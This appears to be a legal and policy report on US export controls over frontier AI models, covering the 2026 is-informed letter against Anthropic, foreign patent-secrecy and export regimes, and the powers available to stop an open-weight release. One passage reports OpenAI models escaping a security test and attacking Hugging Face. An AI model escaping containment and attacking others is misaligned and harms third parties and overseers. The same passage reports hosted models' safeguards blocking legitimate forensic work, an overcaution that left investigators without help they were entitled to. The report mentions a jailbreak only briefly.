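Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly often before June, mainly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Typically, BIS tells a manufacturer that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer whom officials suspect of weapons work. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters often come before a public rule. The June order used the same method but covered all foreign persons worldwide.

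BIS can also send these letters with less review by other departments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. Those departments therefore didn't have to agree before Anthropic's customers lost access.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions on which the letter rested. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a "military-intelligence end user" or serve a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for that concern,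 but it knows of no precedent for using this section to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

The government's best answer is the risk of diversion, where an item sold to a harmless buyer ends up with a forbidden one. For example, a Russian intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Canada. The risk is real, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on anything spies might want. An American could also open an account for the officer, yet the letter did not restrict American users.

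The second ground was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce can impose these controls through a notice requiring one person to get a licence, so the statute does provide for letters like this one. But it applies to technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment.

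Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed that process before treating the models as emerging technology, and whether other public models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If Commerce skipped the process, the second ground is weak and the order depends on the first.

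### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It isn't obvious that Anthropic exports anything when a person in Toronto types a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the outputs, and access to the running model.

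The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Emailing them to Toronto would be an export, and giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needed to fix the safeguards.

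Commerce did not rely on entry 4E091, the Biden-era control on model weights, which was not being enforced. Even if enforced, that entry would not have stopped customers abroad from using either model.

The second possibility is that a model's outputs count as technology, which the EAR define as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items. If a model's answer explained how to develop a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might qualify, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to the user.

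The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Commerce did not issue a rule about outputs. The letter named the two models, did not mention individual answers and identified no controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking, and a rule about outputs would normally block only the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein says Commerce could justify blocking everything only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and whether they worked was the point in dispute over the jailbreak.

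The remaining theory is that export controls cover access to the running model, which is what the letter restricted in practice. Inside the United States, this theory depends on the deemed-export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. The Harvard essay argues that using Fable 5 is not a release, because a customer sends and receives text without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing about the technology.

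For customers abroad, the government has to show that Anthropic sent the model out of the country, even though the weights stayed on the company's servers. Past guidance again goes against the government. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

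In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign use of controlled technology through the internet. Mayer Brown sees this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about whether a power already exists.

The government could reply that enough access amounts to a release. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic had complained that Chinese laboratories were copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though experts can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't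 make answering a question a deemed export.

Concern about distillation also supports a much narrower rule than the one Commerce imposed. Distillation takes a very large number of requests, far more than the ten a day that a lawyer's assistant in Toronto might make, so officials could have asked Anthropic to limit heavy users and look for coordinated accounts.

The essay also argues that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published technology and software, though the company had offered the public access to the models without ever publishing the weights.

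Other laws would not have given the government a much firmer basis for the order. The Treasury Department already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law, to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so that law can cover services as well as goods. But it exempts "informational materials", and Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The Harvard essay finds that no single set of rules clearly supports the order.

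The case for the order is therefore fairly strong for weights, arguable for certain answers and weak for ordinary use. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the attempt to control "mere usage" unprecedented.

### What a court could review

People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which a judge can ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) describes the Act as an attempt to keep the country from slipping into authoritarianism while leaving the government enough flexibility to defend itself. ECRA takes this route away by generally exempting what Commerce does under the statute from the Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

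A judge therefore probably could not have overturned the June letter simply because the jailbreak was trivial or because Commerce had ignored similar models. But bars on judicial review rarely block every challenge. Lawfare, writing about a different statute in the Pentagon dispute, explained that such a bar doesn't protect actions that exceed the agency's powers under the statute. Courts can also generally hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly excluded them.

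The question of whether ordinary use is an export could survive because it concerns the limits of Commerce's power. A claim that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views could also survive. Such arguments had mixed results in the Pentagon cases. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the company over a different supply-chain rule, finding that the defense secretary had stayed within his statutory authority and the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

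One customer did take the export order to court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., to have the order set aside, and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

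According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA and that the models and their answers were protected informational materials. Anthropic was not a party. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access, so no judge ruled on either argument. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that any company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

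The government lifted the restriction after eighteen days, before any court ruled on it, as had happened with the patent secrecy orders on George Davida and the Damnjanovics. An order on an AI model is especially likely to end without court review, because lawsuits usually take much longer than that and a company whose main product is offline has a strong reason to settle rather than wait. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to settle quickly.

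### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. Before the launch, the company had shown the government what the model could do. At the government's request, it limited the first release to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. He thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked "the government picking the customers".

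On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. No public account mentions an is-informed letter to OpenAI. But unlike the journals in the bird flu dispute, OpenAI received the administration's request while a rival's best public model was offline because of a government order.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June executive order had called for, but declined to publish it. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner notes that two weeks after the government punished one company, a second accepted limits, and officials then approved the second company's full release. He warns that a president could use the same process to favour a political party or a company in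 which his family has invested.

The administration's defenders can point out that no law requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model. A company that ignores the framework commits no offence, and BIS would still need legal grounds to act against it. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-administration think tank, praises the June measures as necessary to keep dangerous abilities from China. It also wants the government to learn about powerful models that companies use only internally.

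Kessler's testimony supports Conner's reading. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. That answer gives developers good reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory.

The arrangement still differs from an ordinary licensing law, mostly to the developer's disadvantage. Such a law normally sets the standard a company must meet, a deadline for officials to decide and a route for appeal. The public can't tell whether the August framework has the precise standards and prompt court review that the Justice Department wanted for cryptography licences in 1978. Whether the Constitution requires them for AI models depends on how far the First Amendment covers a model, which the June dispute did not settle.

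Anthropic and Conner both accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a release. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. In June, Anthropic objected that the government had acted without a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

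### One company's copies

The letter worked despite doubts about its legal basis. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic controlled all copies of the weights, and customers could reach the models only through servers that the company could block them from using. Lutnick therefore had to persuade or frighten only one company, without having to find users or act abroad.

Forrest and Reddie (2026) warn in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that action after a release may fail with open models. If Anthropic had put Fable 5's weights online on 9 June, people around the world would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived.

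## Secrecy and export laws in other countries

The June letter went to an American company, but foreign developers are subject mainly to their own governments' laws. Britain, Japan, China and the European Union have laws similar to the American ones. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on the weights of its most advanced models.

### Patent secrecy in Britain, Japan and China

Britain's Intellectual Property Office (IPO) screens every patent application it receives, according to the IPO's *National security checks on patent applications*. Section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 lets the head of the office, the comptroller, forbid or restrict publication of information that might harm national security. The comptroller works from a list of sensitive technologies supplied by the Defence Secretary.

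The comptroller can also act to protect public safety, a ground that the American law lacks. If an application described an easy way to make poison gas from household products, the comptroller could hold it back even if the method had no military value. An order on this ground lapses three months after the office would normally have published the application, unless a minister confirms the danger.

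A minister also reviews national security orders and must reconsider them at least once a year. The office's manual, *Section 22*, describes this review, the applicant's rights and the penalties, which include up to two years in prison. An inventor who suffers hardship may receive a payment only if the minister thinks it reasonable and the Treasury agrees.

*Secure Patents* (Leaning 2022), a presentation by a senior examiner in the office's security section, puts the number of secret applications at around 100 a year. The office receives roughly 20,000 applications a year, so about one in 200 is secret, compared with one secrecy order for every 5,000 applications in the United States. The comparison is rough because far more foreign companies apply directly to the American office.

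The IPO publishes its list of sensitive technologies with parts blacked out. The UK Patent Office's *Technology which may be subject to section 22* says that an invention in a listed category does not automatically receive a secrecy order. British residents once needed permission to apply for any patent abroad unless they had first applied at home and waited six weeks. The Patents Act 2004 narrowed this rule to military technology and other information that might harm national security or public safety.

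Japan had no general secrecy system for patent applications after the Second World War until May 2024, when the patent provisions of its Economic Security Promotion Act took effect. Patent examiners first check whether an application falls into one of 25 technical fields, such as stealth aircraft, submarines and uranium enrichment. They send sensitive applications to the Cabinet Office for a fuller review. In ten of the fields, which have many civilian uses, the system covers only inventions with a military purpose or a link to government research.

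The Cabinet Office must consider both the danger of publication and the effect of secrecy on industry. Before ordering secrecy, it also gives the inventor a chance to withdraw the application. An order lasts up to a year and is renewable. The government must compensate the inventor for losses that ordinarily follow from the order. None of the 25 fields covers AI models as such.

Anyone who completes an invention in China, whatever their nationality, must request a secrecy review before applying for a patent abroad. An inventor who skips the review can't get a Chinese patent on the invention. China can also grant a patent and keep it secret, which the United States does not do.

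All three systems apply only when someone files a patent application or plans to file one. A developer in London, Tokyo or Beijing who uploads weights without seeking a patent avoids them, just as an American developer avoids the US system.

### Export law and the first upload

Export laws are more relevant to weights because they cover electronic transfers. Most exclude information that is already public, but a developer about to publish a model needs to know whether the first upload is also excluded.

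British law gives some protection to developers who publish their models. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control transfers of technology by any means, including email, but section 8 bars them from restricting the release of information to the general public unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it must. Ministers could argue that requiring a licence to release a very dangerous model meets that test. They would need Parliament to remove the protection altogether, whereas the similar protection in the United States is mainly in a regulation that BIS can amend.

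Japan's export rules are more explicit. They exempt transfers of technology that is already public and transfers intended to make technology public.

The European Union's dual-use regulation is less clear. An export includes making software available electronically to people outside the EU, so an upload can count as one. The regulation excludes software that "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Read literally, this exclusion covers someone who shares a file that is already public, but perhaps not the person who first publishes it. The Dutch government took a similarly narrow view when it required a licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu manuscript.

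Most models don't need an EU export licence, because a developer normally needs one only for items on the EU's control list. The 2025 edition of the list added quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, but no general entry for model weights. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used it in 2023 for chipmaking machines.

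Suppose a Paris company planned to publish a model that the French government considered dangerous. France could try to require a licence under Article 9. But sending most dual-use items from one EU country to another is not an export, so the company could pass the weights to a German subsidiary. Germany would then have to decide whether to enforce the French control.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which applies whether or not a model is exported, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American Diffusion Rule. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

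Under Article 93, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model or to restrict its availability on the European market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who refuse, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is the clearest European power over an open release, but developers do not need approval before releasing a model. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be months before release. An order after the upload would be too late to prevent the release, and it is uncertain whether the Commission could forbid a first upload, because the Act mainly regulates models already on the market.

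Özcan and colleagues explain that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, because they can't easily monitor misuse afterwards.

### From reports to a draft in China

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. According to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, the limits could apply to both closed and open-weight models. One source said officials had also suggested making the theft or leak of AI systems an offence under national security law. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that the sources did not know whether or when any limits would take effect.

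The first official act came on 16 October, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which announced the draft, invited comments until 15 November and ordered exporters to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately.

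China has used this catalogue in a dispute over software before. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) recounts that China added algorithms in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it to an American company. The catalogue rests on China's foreign trade law, not its dual-use rules, so it can protect an industrial lead as well as national security. The October draft also covers solar panel manufacturing.

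The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

- the developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities

The first figure matches the American Diffusion Rule, but it would not have covered any Chinese model released by 20 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest of these used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four recent Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters.

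Chinese developers can build such large models with limited computing power because many of their models use only some of their parameters at a time. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each fragment of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each fragment. Reaching the computing threshold would therefore require:

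10^26 operations ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion fragments of text

A model of the same size that used all its parameters would cross the computing threshold after training on about 7 trillion tokens. The parameter test covers models that the computing test does not, though a developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with just under two trillion parameters.

The top-ten test is much vaguer. The draft doesn't name a body to do the ranking, and ChinaTalk points out that models could be ranked by usage, so a small, cheap model could qualify because it was popular.

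Separate entries depend on a model's training data or use. The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and require a licence for those trained on "important data". Both are categories in Chinese security law. Sending the weights abroad could break the rule even if the data stayed in China. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, describes an exception for models whose training data is no more than 0.1 percent important data, if they meet further safety conditions. The draft would also ban exports of certain tools that write malicious code for attacks on infrastructure or government systems.

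### How the draft treats an open release

Under the draft, a developer's obligations depend on how foreigners would use the model. The table applies to models that would need a licence under the three tests above.

| How foreign users get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, as a hosted model | No licence |
| In a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
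| On a customer's servers abroad | Licence |
| As newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| As weights already in the public domain | No licence |

The Chinese draft controls the transfer of the technology itself but not the use of hosted models, which is almost the reverse of the June order on Anthropic's models. Transferring the technology is easier to describe as an export than using a hosted model is.

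The draft also differs from the American exclusion for published material, because it exempts weights only once they are public. The first release of a restricted model would count as an export, though MOFCOM promises quick approval. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that MOFCOM's spokesperson said such exports could proceed once registered.

An automatic licence that officials always grant would work much like the American notice rule for encryption code, under which the government was notified of a release but could not refuse it. But MOFCOM has not published all the details, and it could later make approval less automatic. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models, though it is not doing so now.

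### What is already in force

The registration duty has applied since 16 October. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that imposed such a duty at the draft stage. Exporters must register if they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or transfer control of its owner to a foreign company. They must also register exports already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies that registering is different from obtaining an export licence, which the draft would require only after it became final.

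The announcement does not mention open releases by name, but the registration form asks about exports without a contract, which may be meant to cover them. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that a state media account said on 23 October that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing. The account also said that AI companies could carry on business as usual. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) links the account to the state broadcaster CCTV. MiniMax said its registration covered some recent and forthcoming models.

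On 20 November, Akin still described the catalogue changes as a proposal and considered the scope of both the draft and the registration duty unsettled. By then, China had therefore imposed a duty to report, but not yet the new licence requirement or a ban on open releases.

Some companies had already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. The draft may have encouraged this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba had already kept a top model closed by April, a decision Transpacifica attributes to business reasons.

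### A model from a country that allows its release

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with the leading hosted models, they blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai in China, on its own hardware. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the model helped the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

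An American ban on releasing American weights would not have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 or a criminal in Ohio from downloading it, because Z.ai had published the model from a country that allowed the release.

The US government can put pressure on foreign developers. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies and adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to listed companies. A listing could make it harder for Z.ai to get American chips for its next model, but it would not remove GLM-5.2 from anyone's computer or, by itself, make downloading the model illegal.

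How much time a country gains by acting alone depends on how far ahead its developers are. Uren cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persisted and Chinese companies kept publishing, an American ban would keep a new ability out of open models for less than a year.

Beijing's decisions currently matter more for the supply of open models, because Chinese companies produce nearly all the up-to-date ones, according to Transpacifica. If China began refusing licences, its future models might not be released abroad, while the old ones remained in use. If the United States also restricted releases, users would have to wait for a developer in a third country, such as France's Mistral, to publish a comparable model.

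## Which powers could stop an open-weight release

The American government has its best chance of stopping a release when the developer is American and has not yet posted the weights. Suppose a company in Seattle announces that it will post a new model's weights publicly next Monday. It trained the model with its own money, has filed no patent application and holds no government contract. The company's tests suggest that the model is very good at breaking into computer networks, and some officials want to stop the release.

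The announcement matters because officials might not otherwise have known. Under the voluntary framework the administration finished in August 2026, developers can show the government a model before releasing it. But Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes both banning open models and exempting them from requirements to reduce their risks.

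The table applies six existing laws to the Seattle company's plan.

| Power | Does it reach the file, and whom does it bind? | A week before | In the hour of posting | A week later | Main constitutional objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | No, without a patent application; binds applicants | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Prior restraint on an inventor's own work |
| Atomic Energy Act | Only if the weights contain Restricted Data; binds anyone | Injunction | Emergency injunction, if a judge acts in time | Prosecution, including of people who repost the file | Prior restraint; people can't know what is secret |
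| Is-informed letter | Yes while the weights are unpublished; binds the recipient | Licence requirement, though it may not cover publication | Same dispute; a fast takedown may limit copying | Penalties for the company, little power over copies | Licensing without clear standards or prompt court review |
| Arms export rules | Only if weights are a listed item or contain technical data; bind exporters | Licence requirement | Demand to take the file down | Penalties and further takedown demands | Same as for the letter |
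| Emergency economic powers | Doubtful, because of the exception for informational materials; bind people under US jurisdiction | Ban on transfers to foreigners | Same ban | Sanctions on foreign users | Restriction on the exchange of information |
| Defense Production Act | Reaches information about the model, probably not its release; binds the company | Demand for test results | Same demand | Same demand | Compelled disclosure |

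Most people would need hours to download a terabyte of weights, so a quick takedown could leave them with an incomplete copy. At ten gigabits per second, a speed common in data centres, the download takes about 13 minutes, so officials would have to act within minutes of posting to stop those downloads too. If another business hosts the file, officials would also have to reach that business, because a letter to the developer doesn't bind it.

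### Powers that depend on what the file contains

The Atomic Energy Act could not stop the release of the Seattle model if hacking is the model's only dangerous skill. To get an injunction, the Attorney General would need evidence that the model could also reveal nuclear secrets. With that evidence, the Act would be the most durable of the six powers. It binds the company and anyone who downloads the weights and reposts them. In 1979, Judge Warren also refused to treat mistakenly released reports as public, which suggests that a leak would not end the restriction, though other courts need not follow him.

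The arms export rules cover items on the Munitions List and "technical data", the information needed to design, develop, operate or produce those items. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a hosted model's answers can be technical data, because the definition does not depend on whether a person or a machine produced the information. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested models from four leading American developers with plain questions about several categories of weapons. Each model produced information that the rules would probably control in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything to test whether the answers were correct.

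The article does not address open-weight models. To stop the Seattle release on this basis, the State Department would have to claim that a file contains technical data if users can extract that data by asking the right question. Zhang and Henderson make a similar argument about nuclear secrets. The argument is too broad when applied to weapons in general. If a single controlled answer were enough, all four developers' models would need arms export licences, and any foreign engineer with access to the weights might have received an illegal export. The 1978 Edler ruling also weighs against the argument because it required technical data to relate significantly and directly to a listed item.

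The department could try to avoid this problem by adding model weights to the Munitions List by name. The company might then be unable to challenge the listing in court, just as Phil Karn could not challenge the listing of his encryption disk.

Publishing a listed item would not exempt it from the arms rules as easily as from the Commerce Department's rules. Just Security explains that the arms rules' "public domain" exclusion depends on particular channels, such as bookshops and libraries. The State Department has also insisted that people need permission before putting technical data in the public domain. In 2015 it proposed stating this requirement explicitly in the rules, while maintaining that it was already the law.

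This reading would let officials require a licence before a first posting, but it invites a constitutional challenge. The Seattle company has no foreign partner and merely knows that people abroad may use its file. The Justice Department concluded in 1981 that requiring a licence for technical data in that situation was presumptively unconstitutional. The government would have to show that weights differ from the information the department was considering.

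The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones, allocate scarce materials and services, and collect information from industry. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report to the Commerce Department. Officials could demand the Seattle company's test results in the week before release, and the results might support action under another law. But the power to allocate scarce goods is a poor basis for forbidding publication, because the company could give the government a copy of the weights and still have the same file to post.

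### Whether a licence requirement can come before publication

An is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received in June is the quickest tool. In one respect it would fit the Seattle release better than it fit Anthropic's case, because Anthropic's customers used a hosted model, and it was doubtful that this counted as an export. Hoefer points out that the regulations already address releasing a file. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order likewise says that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

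The difficulty is that section 734.7 excludes published material from the EAR. Mayer Brown notes that section 744.22(b), the military intelligence provision Commerce cited in June, applies only to items "subject to the EAR". Before the release, the Seattle company's weights are unpublished, so BIS can require a licence to email them to a partner in Brazil. Once anyone can download them, they are outside the regulations. It is unclear from the text which rule governs posting the weights.

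The government could argue that the weights remain unpublished until the public can get them, and that the act of publishing them also makes them available to foreigners. A licence requirement that BIS imposed on Friday would then still apply at noon on Monday. Otherwise, a company barred from sending the file to one customer in Beijing could give it to everyone there by publishing it. The government would also have better evidence of diversion than it had against Anthropic, because any military intelligence service could download the file anonymously.

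The company could reply that BIS evidently read the exclusion as covering a first upload when it wrote the Diffusion Rule. The exclusion also protects journal manuscripts before the public sees them. And BIS wrote special rules for posting encryption software and gun files, which suggests that its ordinary rules did not already require a licence for posting. That last point is weaker, because the special rules also keep those files under control after posting.

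The company may also be able to avoid a controlled export by uploading the weights in two steps. It could first copy them to a private page on an American hosting site. If the servers are in the United States and no foreign employee can open the file, this exports nothing. The company could then make the page public, so that the weights are arguably already published when the first foreign download starts. In 1996 Commerce closed this gap for encryption software by treating the posting itself as an export, but it has no similar rule for weights.

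The company has the better argument under the current rules, mainly because BIS has read the exclusion the same way. It still might not risk posting the weights, because a wilful violation of the export statute can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and its lawyers couldn't promise that a court would accept their reading. If the company sued first, the judge would have to decide quickly whether to suspend the letter. The judge might reason, as Judge Davis did in a 2016 case over gun files, that a wrongful release is permanent, unlike a wrongful delay. A letter with a weak legal basis could therefore hold up the release for weeks or months.

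BIS could remove most of the doubt about timing by amending section 734.7 before Monday to require a licence for posting certain weights. The June 2026 executive order would not prevent this because, as Wilson Sonsini notes, its disclaimer of mandatory licensing does not address export controls. The company would then have to rely mainly on the First Amendment, or argue that Congress never gave Commerce such broad power.

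If the company ignored a letter and posted the weights anyway, it could be prosecuted for the upload. But people who downloaded the weights could argue, as they could with a stolen file, that the weights were now published. If they were right, a second letter would do little.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In the Seattle case, the weights stop being a chokepoint at noon on Monday. Officials could still restrict exports of the chips needed to run or retrain the model, but this would not affect anyone who already had enough chips.

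### Emergency powers and the Berman Amendment

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can restrict many dealings with foreigners if he declares an emergency over a serious threat that comes largely from abroad. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this power covers exports and dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Seattle company has no foreign customer and asks for no payment, so it would be hard to identify a foreigner who had an interest in the file before anyone downloaded it.

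The bigger obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994 to keep sanctions from blocking the exchange of books, films and other information. It bars the president from using the emergency law to regulate, directly or indirectly, the export of "informational materials" in any format, whether or not anyone pays for them. The statute's list of examples, which includes publications, photographs and CD-ROMs, is open-ended.

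The company would argue that weights are information in an electronic format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the amendment when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, but the judges were mainly concerned with the videos and other content that people shared through the app. A dispute over the app's own code would be a closer comparison to weights.

The government would answer that people download weights to run them, whereas they read a book or watch a film. The amendment also excludes some materials that the government already controls for export, so a valid export control on weights could weaken the company's protection. Legion LegalTech abandoned its lawsuit over the June order, leaving the question undecided.

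The Berman Amendment could also weaken an is-informed letter. Commerce's second legal ground in June was its power over emerging technology, which does not cover materials the amendment protects. If weights are informational materials, a letter to the Seattle company would have to rely on the military intelligence provision alone.

### Whether weights are speech

In 2024, when Commerce asked for comments on open-weight models, a professor from Cornell's First Amendment Clinic warned that export controls might fail in court. The professor cited Bernstein's victory over the encryption rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024), but Bernstein wanted to publish source code rather than weights.

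Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, considers it decisive that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that weights generally express nothing, so a limit on sharing dangerous ones is aimed at what they do. It notes that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

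*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights. Under this view, the Seattle company could have a right to publish a paper explaining its training method but no right to publish the resulting weights. The distinction is useful to the government because a reader of the paper still needs enough computing power to train a model, while someone who downloads the weights does not.

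Mark and Scher rely partly on a mistaken account of Bernstein's case. They write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, but Judge Fletcher's withdrawn opinion left that question open. Their conclusion about weights may still be right, but Bernstein's case doesn't establish it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a shorter summary of the project, says more cautiously that the First Amendment may give algorithms or outputs "some degree of protection", and an accompanying note calls the analysis a starting point.

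Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. A restriction would then have to pass strict scrutiny, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. The essay concedes that the point is contestable and that governments can still regulate AI systems.

Training a model on speech does not necessarily make its weights speech. An anthology of other people's poems is speech, but a spam filter trained on the same poems may not be. A court would also want to know what the company communicates by posting the weights, and to whom. The "pure speech" argument is easier to accept for a model's answers, which people can read, than for a table of a trillion numbers.

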